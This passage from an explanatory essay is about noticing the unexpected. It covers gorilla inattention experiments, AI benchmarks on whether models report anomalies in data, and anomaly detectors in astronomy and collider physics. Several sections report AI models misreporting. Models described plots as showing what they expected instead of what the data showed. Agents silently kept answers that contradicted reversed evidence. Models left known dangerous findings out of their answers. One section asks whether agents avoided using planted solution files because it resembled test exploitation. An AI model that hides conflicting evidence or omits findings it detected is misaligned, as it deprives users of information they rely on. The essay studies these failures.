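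Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla. This exaggerates the difference, because 4.8 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 40% of the students with hypotheses had found it (odds of 2 to 3), an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 76% of the others did, which is less than double. The experiment had only 33 students, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

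A larger version had 164 students, of whom 119 received hypotheses and 45 did not. According to *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post about the experiment, the students with hypotheses were again much less likely to notice the gorilla. But the students without hypotheses were also told to "examine the data appropriately" and say what they noticed, while the others had to choose a statistical test and do calculations. The more open-ended instructions may explain some of the difference.

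In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked radiologists to search for nodules, small lumps that can be cancerous. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) report in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that 83% of the radiologists missed the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of a nodule. Shin (2026) writes in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* that many of them had looked straight at it. Shin also cites a more ordinary mistake, in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity because they had been asked whether the patient had a melanoma. All these doctors had broad knowledge of the world as well as years of training, so general intelligence evidently doesn't guarantee noticing the unexpected.

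Felin and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about discovery from such experiments. They compare the student experiment to a magician's misdirection and argue that a gorilla in health data matters no more than a gorilla-shaped cloud does to a meteorologist. Everyone already knows what a gorilla looks like, whereas a discovery is new. Their main objection is that observation always needs a hypothesis, if only a hunch about what might be worth measuring. Radiologists asked to look for something unusual would presumably have found the gorilla.

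Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that their critics stretch the word "hypothesis" to cover every expectation. They use it to mean an idea that a researcher sets out to test. They distinguish this from background knowledge, and agree that an explorer needs as much background knowledge as possible. Their example comes from the research of Denis Noble, one of the critics, whose colleagues measured an electrical current in the heart that switched on in an unexpected way. They called it the "funny" current. They hadn't set out to test anything about it, but they knew what normal heart currents looked like. It turned out to be a sodium current that they had mistaken for a potassium one, and Noble and a colleague spent five years rebuilding the mathematical theory of the heartbeat.

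The reply also shows that the gorilla measured only whether the students had plotted the data, since they could test their three hypotheses without a plot, and many did. The students who missed the gorilla never looked at the picture, which a laboratory can prevent by having software plot everything. The radiologists failed differently, because they looked and still did not report what was there.

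Both sides think that noticing depends on prior expectations, though their titles suggest less agreement. Yanai and Lercher add that at the limits of scientific knowledge, a researcher needs a deep understanding of a field to recognize a pattern as surprising. A specialist or even a good narrow predictor might have that depth in one subject.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Good predictions don't guarantee that a system has learned the principle behind them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets. A model that had learned orbits through Newton's law of gravity should have predicted these forces accurately. Instead, its predictions were poor, and the formula that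 best described them was not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This supports the premise that narrow predictors lack the knowledge to interpret their own anomalies. A model like this could have flagged Mercury's drift as a departure from its forecast, but it had no general law of gravity for anyone to revise, even though that law belongs to the model's own field. The result comes from one model and one kind of training, so it doesn't show that a narrow predictor can never learn such a law.

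### Models that report what they expect

General AI models have plenty of background knowledge, but it can hinder them. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (February 2025) tested two general models, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the gorilla dataset with the open instructions and no hypotheses. Both drew a scatterplot and described averages and correlations, but did not mention the plot's odd shape. When given the plot as an image, ChatGPT said that the points seemed to form an artistic pattern by accident. Claude described curves and bands that real measurements would not form and concluded that the data were artificial or heavily processed.

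Neither model mentioned a gorilla, but Claude gave a correct attribution, which is more useful to a scientist than naming the animal. The models may not have received images of the plots their code drew, which would have put them in the same position as the students who never plotted the data. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one conversation with each model, and both models have long since been replaced.

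Researchers at Posit, a data analysis software company, built bluffbench, a proper test of the same problem (Couch and Altman, 2025, *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*). They secretly altered well-known datasets and asked models to plot the data and interpret the plot. In a dataset about cars, for example, they reversed the horsepower figures so that more powerful cars appeared more fuel-efficient. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the usual relationship, although the plot showed the opposite.

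Couch and Altman altered 11 familiar datasets in this way and ran each model three times on each. They also invented 13 datasets with labels that suggested a different pattern from the one in the numbers. In one of these, exam scores barely depended on study time, except that students who studied 20 to 25 hours a week did extremely well. Posit reports that in November 2025 the three models got fewer than 10% of the altered datasets right, and 50% to 65% of the invented ones.

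Weak vision can't explain most of this, because the same models scored 67% to 85% when the columns had generic names. Posit then tried several remedies on Claude Opus 4.5, including a private scratchpad, more reasoning, and a second model that first described the plot in words, but none raised its score on the altered datasets above about 10%. The researchers also wrote the start of an agent's answer, including the correct interpretation, but the agent went on to contradict it.

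Newer models solved most of the problem without any such remedy. These are the successive record scores on the altered familiar datasets:

| Model | Released | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

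Claude Fable 5 might have scored even higher, because almost all of its failures came on datasets that triggered a biology safety filter, which passed the request to an older model. Posit warns that the test may have been in newer models' training data. But its researchers later tried similar tricks in longer, more realistic sessions, and these mostly failed to fool current models, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation.

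Prior knowledge still interferes in harder tasks. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents 18 multiple-choice questions that they could answer by analysing single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in each of many cells. Ten questions were about particular genes, and others were about matters such as the proportions of different cell types. Zhang and Li also made versions of each dataset in which they removed the evidence for the right answer, or reversed it so that the data supported another option. They checked every change with a statistic chosen in advance.

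Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) averaged 95% on the original data and 83% with no data, so they could reach most of the answers from memory or by ruling out the other options. With reversed evidence, they followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When Zhang and Li counted only the correct answers for which the agent also responded to both the missing data and the reversed evidence, the score fell to 41%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did about as badly.

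The format explains part of this. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene that marks the cells lining blood vessels. The agent noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway because it was the only option left. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents picked the old answer less than half as often after the evidence for it was removed. The extra option did not help when the evidence was reversed, because the reversed data did support an answer.

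Sticking to the original answer can also be reasonable. A biologist who is 99% sure of a gene's role, and then sees data that favour another answer by 10 to 1, should still be about 91% sure of the first. But she should report the conflict, because it may be either an error in the data or a discovery. Most of the runs that kept the original answer did not mention a conflict, which was a failure regardless of how much the agents should have trusted the data.

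To test whether knowledge caused the problem, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in the ten gene questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data dropped from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with the data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents were able to analyse the data, but knowing the genes made them less likely to follow it.

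This complicates the case for broad knowledge. With the names hidden, the agents had little but the data to go on, much like a narrow predictor, and they responded much better to surprising evidence. But an agent that knows a gene only by a code cannot say why a surprising result about it would matter. A laboratory might therefore do well to run the analysis with the names hidden to find anomalies, then have a model or person who knows the names judge their significance.

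### Oddities too faint for the models

Posit built a harder test, bluffbench2, after its original one became too easy. In the new test, the odd pattern is subtle and the labels are not misleading. An agent spends a few turns on routine work with a dataset and then has to draw a plot containing a realistic fault, such as readings from a stuck sensor or a column in the wrong units. In one plot, a few cholesterol values lie exactly on a straight line because someone filled in missing measurements with estimates. An agent earns a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when asked what it sees in the plot.

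Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the best score in July 2026, 16%. Even if all their points had come from half-point answers, they would have mentioned the fault in only about a third of the tasks. They missed the rest even when asked to describe the plot. A model that noticed the faults but was reluctant to mention them would have done much better on that second question.

Posit also blames weak vision for most of the misses. When its researchers made a pattern slightly more obvious, for instance by adding points to the line of cholesterol values, models tended to mention it consistently. The agents also sometimes drew fitted lines over the data without being asked, which made them substantially less likely to notice the fault.

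Broader knowledge of the world would probably do little for a model that can't detect the pattern. A simple program that checks for points on an exact straight line, or for a sensor that keeps giving the same reading, could find some of these faults without any information about what cholesterol is. Posit thinks an attentive human analyst would do very well on bluffbench2, but it reports no scores for people. The model scores are several months old, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have since come out.

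### What a narrow request leaves out

Shin's experiments, from June 2026, remove the problem of vision by giving models text instead of images. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung. Four general models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, a fairly ordinary request, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the dangerous finding in 53% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%, GPT-4o mini in 9%, and GPT-4o in 8%, down 92 percentage points. None of the four mentioned the dangerous finding when told to report only the nodule.

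Results were similar with images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, although it nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the same image.

More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, never mentioned the dangerous finding in response to a narrow request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, mentioning it in at least 83% of cases. When Shin told it not to mention the finding and said that any mention would count as a failure, it still did so in 96% of cases. In one answer, it said it could not "ethically ignore" the finding.

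One objection is that the models were just following instructions. Shin replies that people watching the basketball video missed the gorilla because they too were following instructions, in their case to count passes, so following instructions causes the blindness rather than being an alternative explanation.

That reply is only partly convincing. Viewers of the video generally don't know afterwards that there was a gorilla, whereas a model may have detected the collapsed lung and left it out of the answer. Shin found some evidence of such omission by varying the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, answers averaged 189 characters and hardly ever included the dangerous finding. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 included it 88% of the time, though OpenAI's models still never did. The finding evidently remained available to Haiku, which put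 more in its answers when asked more questions. Shin also attributes the failure to reporting rather than perception.

If a model is told to report only the nodule and omits a collapsed lung, the instruction is enough to explain the omission. A request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, and a good radiologist who received one would still mention the collapsed lung. The user doesn't learn about it whether the model failed to detect it or detected it and left it out. The difference matters mainly for the remedy, since a model that detected the finding but left it out needs a different request rather than better image recognition.

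Shin tried such a remedy on 24 of the scenarios. GPT-4o mini wrote a report on the nodule and left out the dangerous finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the report and the original description and told it to flag any critical finding missing from the report. It flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases. On 24 other scenarios with no second danger, it raised three false alerts. The check requires one extra pass through a model. Shin used two language models, one of them GPT-4o mini, to judge whether each answer mentioned the finding, and checked only some of their judgments by hand.

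The second reviewer had an easier job than someone looking for a serendipitous discovery, because it knew to look for medical dangers, and doctors have a good idea of what those are. Claude Opus 4.8's exception also looks like a safety habit, which might not extend to oddities that are harmless to ignore. If a second model in the imagined biochemical laboratory were asked what was unexpected in the readings, it would very likely mention the dead culture, but it would still have to make the connection to an antibiotic.

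### Solutions that agents leave unused

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents use even the most useful information they come across when nobody has asked them about it. They put complete solutions in the agents' computer environments, either as a file in the working folder or as a command described in the help text as returning the full solution. The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A.

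In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution file in about 80% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. The gap was larger in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps for email, notes and payments. There, gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

The agents were able to use the solutions. When Engländer and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to look for the file and run it, the model did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 56% to 82%. Just asking the model, when the file appeared, to reflect on what it had seen raised use of the file from 37% to 53%. The agents also did not seem to suspect a trap. Another model read the written reasoning from runs in which an agent had passed over a solution and found no case of suspicion.

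An agent might also leave a planted solution alone because using it looks like cheating. Developers try to discourage models from exploiting flaws in a test, and a file called "solution" in a test environment looks like such a flaw. Engländer and colleagues did not give their judging model a category for this reason. The judging model may have placed such cases with agents that preferred their own approach, which never exceeded 5% of the passed-over cases, or with agents that mentioned the solution and did nothing about it. The second group was 45% for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench.

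Several results count against the idea that models ignored the solution mainly because using it seemed like cheating. Renaming the file README.md, which doesn't suggest an answer key, left its use unchanged at about 37%. Allowing gpt-oss-120b more reasoning raised use of the solution from 11% to 37%, although more reasoning should also give a model more chance to worry about cheating. On a third set of tasks, fixing bugs in real software, models never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of the cases where they didn't use it. But written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acted as it did, so concern about cheating could still explain some of the cases.

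The breadth of an agent's training also mattered. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A only on AppWorld tasks and another on a wider range of computer tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44% against 35%). But over ten attempts at each task, it used the planted solution at least once in 27% of tasks, against 42% for the broadly trained version. This partly supports the idea that narrow training makes a system less responsive to the unexpected, but both versions started from the same general model, and the wider range was still only computer tasks. Three attempts to train agents to be more curious all failed.

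In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) tested whether AI agents make the opposite mistake, accepting a result they should doubt. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into a game in which an agent proposes a study, receives a result, and then chooses whether to repeat the study, explore another topic or draw a conclusion. Some results are plausible but false, and an agent gets credit for detecting one only if it immediately asks to repeat the study. The models tested, all released in 2025, included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

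When Cui showed models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many did about as well as guessing. Detection rates could be even lower in the game. Cui thinks keeping up with a long project makes models less sceptical, and Posit likewise reports that the best models still struggle to notice surprising patterns in long, messy sessions.

The drop could have occurred without the agents becoming worse at telling true results from false ones. They asked for repeats far more often after false results than after true ones. An agent that repeats 30 of 100 false results and 2 of 100 true ones, for example, misses most of the false results because it seldom questions any result, but it can clearly distinguish the two kinds to some extent. The scientists Dunbar recorded, by contrast, usually suspected a mistake first. Instructing an agent to repeat any result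 that conflicts with its forecast would be an easy way to give it some of that habit.

### How long such failures last

Findings about AI models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited claims about language models and repeated the tests behind them on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a claim expired if the trend across models had reduced the effect to a fifth of its original size or less. They found that 44% of the claims had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. Most of the claims had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

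The original bluffbench failure fits this pattern well. Between models released in March 2025 and June 2026, also a span of 15 months, the lowest error rate on the altered datasets fell from 91% to 27%. The later rate is about 30% of the earlier one, so under Queen and Zou's cut-off the failure would count as weakened but not yet expired. However, they fit a trend to many models, while this comparison uses only the best ones. The low scores on bluffbench2 may well improve in the same way, because better vision should help and models already catch slightly clearer versions of the same faults.

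Most of the expired claims described failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations. The claims that persisted or grew stronger mostly concerned preferences and judgment, such as the claim that models acting as judges favour their own output. The omissions Shin found seem closer to this second group, since they depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was. They could disappear as soon as a developer trains against them, as the case of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests, or last for years if customers like short answers that stick to the question.

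The failure to follow altered evidence may last the longest. Zhang and Li found it in models from late 2026, and the most accurate models were no better at responding to the evidence. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the Claude models, responded best, though partly because it often changed its answer without reporting that evidence was missing. If stored knowledge causes the failure, models with more stored knowledge could fail more often. A few changes to the procedure, such as hiding names and allowing an agent to answer that the data are insufficient, already reduce the problem considerably.

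Human inattentional blindness has no comparable record of improvement. Shin cites research in which experience did not protect radiologists from missing real disease, and some in which greater expertise made the blindness worse. Posit believes people are still better than current models at noticing faint oddities in data. That may be right, but these experiments can't establish it, because only the gorilla scatterplot was given to both people and AI models, and the two models tested came out in 2024.

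## Anomaly detectors at work in astronomy, physics and medicine

In the gorilla studies and the plotting tests, the experimenters planted the oddity. Observatories collect far more data than anyone can look at, and nobody knows in advance what it contains. Lochner notes in *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should detect over 10 million changes in the sky a night. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than nine years without sleep to look at a single night's changes. Astronomers have therefore used anomaly detectors on real data for years, and the results show fairly directly how much of the work of discovery software can do without general understanding.

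### How Astronomaly ranks objects

*Astronomaly* (Lochner and Bassett, 2020) describes a program that combines an anomaly detector with active learning, in which an expert rates a few items and the software reranks the rest. The program first reduces each image, spectrum or record of a star's brightness to a short list of numbers, called features. For each galaxy, Lochner and Bassett fitted ellipses to its outline at several brightness levels and used the ellipses' properties as features. An isolation forest then gives every object a raw anomaly score. An astronomer rates the highest-scoring objects from 0 (irrelevant) to 5 (very interesting), and another program uses these ratings to predict how the astronomer would rate the rest.

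Astronomaly combines the raw score S with the predicted rating:

new score = S × tanh(δ − 1 + arctanh(u))

Here u is the predicted rating, rescaled to the range 0.1 to 0.95, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The term δ equals e^(d/d₀), where d is the distance between the object's features and those of the nearest object the astronomer has rated, and d₀ is the average of these distances.

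Suppose an object has a raw score of 0.8 and a predicted rating of 0. If its features match those of an object the astronomer rejected, d = 0 and the score drops to 0.08. The score is 0.51 at half the average distance and 0.76 at the average distance. Rejecting an object therefore lowers the scores of its near-copies, while unfamiliar objects stay near the top until someone has looked at them. In tests on galaxy images and simulated data, this feedback roughly doubled the number of interesting anomalies among the first 100 objects.

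The choice of features limits what the program can find. Volunteers on the Galaxy Zoo website, where the public sorts galaxy images, noticed a rare type of small, green, star-forming galaxy, later called a "green pea". Lochner and Bassett point out that Astronomaly would have missed these, because ellipses carry no information about colour.

Astronomers have since used neural networks to learn features from the images. The learned features grouped odd galaxies together very well, but often placed them among ordinary galaxies, where an isolation forest gives them low anomaly scores. In a related attempt, Daniel Muthukrishna and colleagues trained a network to forecast the next point in a record of an object's brightness, planning to flag large errors. Lochner reports that the attempt failed because the network could fit nearly any source, so it rarely made large errors. Accurate prediction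 helps a narrow system detect anomalies only if its forecasts fail when something strange happens.

### Unusual or interesting

*Astronomaly Protege* (Lochner and Rudnick, 2024) dealt with the crowding problem by dropping the anomaly score and predicting an astronomer's interest directly from the ratings. It chooses which objects to show next based partly on their predicted interest and partly on the uncertainty of that prediction, so that it keeps exploring.

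They tested it on 1,031 radio sources from MeerKAT, a South African radio telescope. Lochner had rated all of them from 1 to 5 and given 86 a score of 4 or 5. An astronomer with time for only 100 would have found this many of the 86:

| Order of viewing | Interesting sources in the first 100 |
|---|---|
| Random | 8 |
| Most complex shape first | 20 |
| Astronomaly, with ellipse features | 32 |
| Protege, with learned features | 48 |

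Thavhana, Nyirenda and Lochner (2026), in *Improving Early Detection of Scientifically Interesting Radio Sources Using Enhanced Isolation Forest*, ranked the same 1,031 sources by unusualness alone, with no ratings to learn from. Their four versions of the isolation forest ranked a random interesting source above a random uninteresting one 65% to 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One version put six interesting sources in its top ten, but they ran each version with only one random seed. Lochner concludes that "anomalous is not the same as interesting", and unusualness is evidently a weak guide to what astronomers care about.

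The test measures how well software reproduces one astronomer's taste. Lochner and Rudnick accept this and define an interesting source as whatever a researcher or community decides is interesting. Rudnick has studied radio galaxies for decades, while Lochner was fairly new to them. When both rated the same 100 sources, their scores correlated at 0.70 and differed by more than one point in 12% of cases, even though they had often discussed what they found interesting.

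Protege also found sources that its trainers, Lochner and Rudnick, had passed over, including a faint halo with a remarkably long filament at the centre of a galaxy cluster. They had rated it low but thought it worth studying when they looked again. Most of the interesting sources that Protege missed had faint outer parts. The software received images on a plain brightness scale, which hid those parts, while the astronomers viewed a version that brightened them. Fixing this requires experience with radio images but does not require broad general knowledge.

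The best-known discovery made with Astronomaly is SAURON, an uneven ring of radio emission that resembles no known source. It may be the remnant of a merger between two supermassive black holes, but its physics is still unsettled. The software flagged the ring without having been set to look for rings, and radio astronomers then recognized that it was new.

### A hundred million Hubble images

The largest of these searches used AnomalyMatch, a program developed at the European Space Agency. *AnomalyMatch* (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program trains a neural network to classify images as anomalous or ordinary, starting from as few as five to ten labelled anomalies. The network also learns from unlabelled images. When it confidently labels a slightly altered copy of one of these images, training pushes it to give a heavily distorted copy the same label. The user then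 corrects the top-ranked results and retrains the network. After three rounds of correction on two standard test collections, 76% to 94% of the images in the top 1% were anomalies.

O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, ran it on the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. The final pass took two and a half days. They looked at the 5,000 images with the highest scores, many of which showed the same object:

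| Stage of the Hubble search | Number |
|---|---|
| Images searched | 99.6 million |
| Top-ranked images inspected | 5,000 |
| Separate objects among them | 1,339 |
| False alarms (ordinary objects or image faults) | 163 |
| Objects that fitted no known class | 43 |
| Objects absent from the scientific literature | 810 |

Only about 12% of the objects were false alarms. By then O'Ryan and Gómez had labelled 1,400 training images, 1,025 of which showed ordinary galaxies, star fields or image faults, so the network had learned a lot about what not to flag. Nobody has searched the rest of the archive, so the number of anomalies the network ranked too low is unknown.

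O'Ryan and Gómez originally set out to find edge-on protoplanetary disks, which are disks of dust around young stars that look like hamburgers from the side. They started with three images of them and found no new ones. During training, however, other odd shapes kept scoring highly, such as colliding galaxies and gravitational lenses, where one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it into an arc. The astronomers decided they wanted those too and added them to the training set. If they had kept the original target, they would have marked every colliding galaxy as a mistake and the network would have learned to rank such galaxies lower, repeating the error of the biochemical laboratory that threw away its antibiotic.

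Most of the 810 objects are new examples of known types, and colliding galaxies are the largest group. The 43 unclassifiable objects are more likely to include a new kind of object. O'Ryan, who did the sorting, could not identify them from their shapes and found nothing written about them, so the team published the images for other astronomers to study. The software reduced 99.6 million images to a list that one person could read, but someone still has to explain those 43 objects.

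### Telling artifacts from discoveries

False alarms are a much bigger problem in records of changing brightness. The SNAD project, an international group of astronomers and software developers, searches data from the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a camera in California that repeatedly photographs the sky. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAD* that 68% of the outliers in one of the group's early studies were bogus, with causes such as image faults and processing errors. In a later search with active learning, the group inspected 2,100 outliers from about 26.5 million brightness records, a manageable number for a small team. About one in twenty of these outliers, 104 in total, were likely supernovae (exploding stars), and 57 of those were new.

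SNAD members also labelled thousands of objects, about half of them artifacts, and trained a classifier to recognize the artifacts. Adding the classifier's output as another feature in the anomaly search considerably reduced the number of artifacts that reached the experts. Recognizing these artifacts takes detailed knowledge of one camera, which specialists have and a narrow classifier can learn.

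The best method for one kind of data can be the worst for another. Sreejith and Nichol (2026), in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, tested Astronomaly, Protege and SNAD's PineForest. PineForest starts with an isolation forest and repeatedly replaces the random trees that are worst at separating the objects the user labels anomalous from those the user labels ordinary. Each method received feedback on 100 objects, first in a search for variable stars among 430,431 ZTF brightness records, and then in a search for merging or disturbed galaxies among 283,354 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope.

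| Found in the first 100 objects | PineForest | Astronomaly | Protege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable stars | 78 | 38 | 83 |
| Of these, not in any catalogue | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Artifacts in the star search | 20 | 54 | 14 |
| Merging or disturbed galaxies | 70 | 29 | 19 |

Feedback did not always fix a poor ranking. After 100 ratings, 97 of the next 100 records that Astronomaly recommended were artifacts. Sreejith has worked with the SNAD team, but the results don't all favour that team's software, since Protege found the most variable stars.

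Both targets were well-known types of object, so these tests show how quickly a method learns what a user wants, not how well it finds things nobody has thought to look for. The second row of the table suggests that a method can be good at one without being good at the other. Protege found the most variable stars but the fewest uncatalogued ones, perhaps because it concentrated on stars that closely resembled those it had already found.

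In a separate search, Sreejith looked at 10,000 Euclid images that Protege and PineForest had selected, and picked out 799 odd-looking galaxies. When Sreejith and Nichol examined these more closely, they found that four apparent ring galaxies looked more like gravitational lenses and five apparent lenses looked more like ring galaxies. They ended up with 29 lenses or possible lenses, nine of which were missing from the published Euclid lens catalogues they checked. For one of the others, another team's measurements suggest two galaxies that merely overlap in the picture. Even an expert often cannot tell what an anomaly is from an image alone.

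Fink, a service that filters ZTF's alerts for other astronomers, ranks all the alerts each night and sends the ten most anomalous to experts through Slack and Telegram. Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Anomaly detection in Fink* that the first year of these nightly selections, beginning in January 2023, turned up 33 probable supernovae, 30 of which nobody had reported. For 29 of the 33, the brightness record was almost flat, the opposite of what an exploding star should produce.

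The flat records came from the way ZTF detects change, which is to subtract an older reference image from each new one. In these cases, the survey had taken the reference image while the supernova was shining, so every later image seemed to be missing a star. The signal was a by-product of data processing, and Pruzhinskaya and colleagues list such records among the contaminants in their stream. But the cause was a real explosion that astronomers had overlooked, and some of the records include its early stages, which help show how the star exploded. A filter that removed everything produced by faulty subtraction would have discarded these supernovae.

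Simple filters always carry some risk of this kind. Many of Fink's early anomalies were asteroids, which usually appear only once in any one place. The team removed most of them by requiring at least four measurements in each colour. The same rule would exclude any new kind of flash that was too brief to be measured four times.

### Disagreement about what counts

After ruling out artifacts, experts often disagree about what deserves attention. Fink lets people respond to its alerts with a thumbs up for an anomaly or a thumbs down for something ordinary. By January 2026, 31 volunteers had given about 1,500 responses. Dwarf novae, binary stars that flare up from time to time, were the most common type among both the objects marked as anomalies and those marked as ordinary.

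Feedback improved the ranking where the volunteers agreed. They all marked eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly block each other's light, as ordinary, and after retraining most of these binaries dropped out of the top ranks. For most other types the votes were mixed, so the team plans to train a separate model for each expert.

At ALeRCE, another service that filters ZTF's alerts, 12 experts had to examine 150 top-ranked candidates to find seven they considered scientifically interesting.

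These disagreements can reflect differences in expertise rather than arbitrary judgment. The SNAD team notes that a supernova specialist may overlook a feature in the record of a Cepheid, a type of pulsating star, that a Cepheid specialist would recognize immediately. Deep knowledge of one type of star helps here, but no astronomer has it for every type. A service could send each alert to several specialists, but it would need some way to guess which ones to ask. A broad world model might help with that, even if it contained less information about Cepheids than the person who received the alert already had.

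Most anomalies also need new observations before anyone can explain them, and these must come quickly for objects that fade within weeks. On its first night, Fink flagged an outburst from a rare kind of helium-rich double star. The observer Tomoo Kato had reported an earlier outburst of the same star 20 days before. Fink's team measured it with telescopes in the Caucasus and the Canary Islands, and identified it as one of very few known members of its subclass. Another alert came from a supernova that had brightened once before its main explosion, and the team obtained spectra that no single standard type matched throughout. People alone decided that these two objects were worth telescope time. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues conclude that people must still analyse what a detector finds and put it in context.

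### Would a modern telescope miss the pulsar?

In 2017 the Australian radio astronomer Ray Norris argued that astronomers working with today's telescopes could easily miss a discovery like Jocelyn Bell Burnell's pulsar. He noted that most major astronomical discoveries came from looking at the sky in a new way rather than from testing a hypothesis. Only one of the ten greatest discoveries made with the Hubble telescope was among its stated scientific goals. Bell Burnell succeeded because she knew her instrument well and could look at everything it recorded. Modern telescopes are too complex to know that well and produce too much data to inspect in full. Astronomers mostly see the kinds of object that their software was written to extract, so Norris wanted new surveys to include software designed to search for the unexpected.

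Lochner and Rudnick describe a case that supports him. Before Protege ranked anything, a standard program found the radio sources and described each as a sum of smooth blobs. They kept only sources that needed at least four blobs, since simpler ones are usually featureless dots. This filter removed a star-forming ring in one galaxy cluster, an almost perfect circle that they consider well worth studying, before it reached the detector. Astronomers knew about the ring only because they had already seen it in the images.

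In 2019, two years after Norris made his argument, his own survey produced another example. His colleague Anna Kapińska was looking through new images from ASKAP, an Australian radio telescope, when she noticed a faint circle. The team soon found more, and they became known as odd radio circles. They don't fit the standard models of galaxies that shoot out jets, and only some have a galaxy at the centre. Circles are a common artifact in radio images, so the team had to rule out a fault in the telescope or the processing, which it did partly by observing them with other telescopes.

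Machine searches followed. In 2023 Gary Segal and colleagues reported that a simple measure of the complexity of each patch of the survey could pick out odd radio circles without any description of them. Lochner and Rudnick looked for circular sources among Protege's top recommendations and found several, including SAURON and another ring much like it. The software could therefore have drawn someone's attention to the first circle if it had been running on the right images. That weakens the claim that noticing such things takes a human eye, but the discovery would still have depended heavily on someone running a detector before anyone knew what it might find.

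Norris worries about the first step, and he wants surveys to keep and examine whatever departs from current models of the sky. He does not propose broad knowledge as the remedy. A very knowledgeable AI would also have missed the star-forming ring if it had received only the list of sources with four or more blobs.

### Collisions that nobody can look at again

Astronomers can search Hubble's archive again with better software, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, permanently discard most of their data. Inside the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second at the centres of two giant detectors, ATLAS and CMS. No computer system could store all the data, so each experiment uses a trigger, fast electronics and software that select which crossings to keep. At CMS, the first stage makes each selection within a few microseconds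 and keeps roughly one crossing in 400. A second stage cuts these to at most a few thousand per second.

Traditional triggers work from a list of signs that physicists chose in advance, such as a very energetic electron or muon. A new particle that decayed into something not on the list could have appeared many times without being recorded. This is a severe form of the problem Norris described, because someone who later realized what to look for would have no data to search.

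In 2024 CMS began taking data with an anomaly trigger called AXOL1TL. Its designers trained a small neural network on randomly chosen collisions, with no examples of new physics, and it scores each new collision by how much it differs from the usual ones. It must do this in well under a microsecond, so it can use only a rough summary of the particles' energies and directions. ATLAS has developed a similar trigger. In effect, these networks detect unusual collisions without any understanding of what they would mean, and without a person taking part in the selection.

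Physicists search for new particles by looking for an excess of similar collisions above the number that known physics predicts. A single strange collision isn't enough, because ordinary processes occasionally produce nearly anything. Physicists must also understand exactly how the trigger selects which collisions to record, since the selection itself might create a false excess. Their knowledge is deep but limited to particle physics and the detector.

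The results so far are negative. In 2024 ATLAS published a search in which a network trained on real collisions selected the most unusual ones, and physicists examined nine combinations of particles for signs of something new. CMS published a search that used five anomaly methods on pairs of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. Neither found a significant excess. Both used data selected by earlier triggers, so they are weak evidence about what the anomaly triggers may record. There may also be no new particles within the collider's reach, in which case even the best possible detector would find none.

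### A detector for one disease

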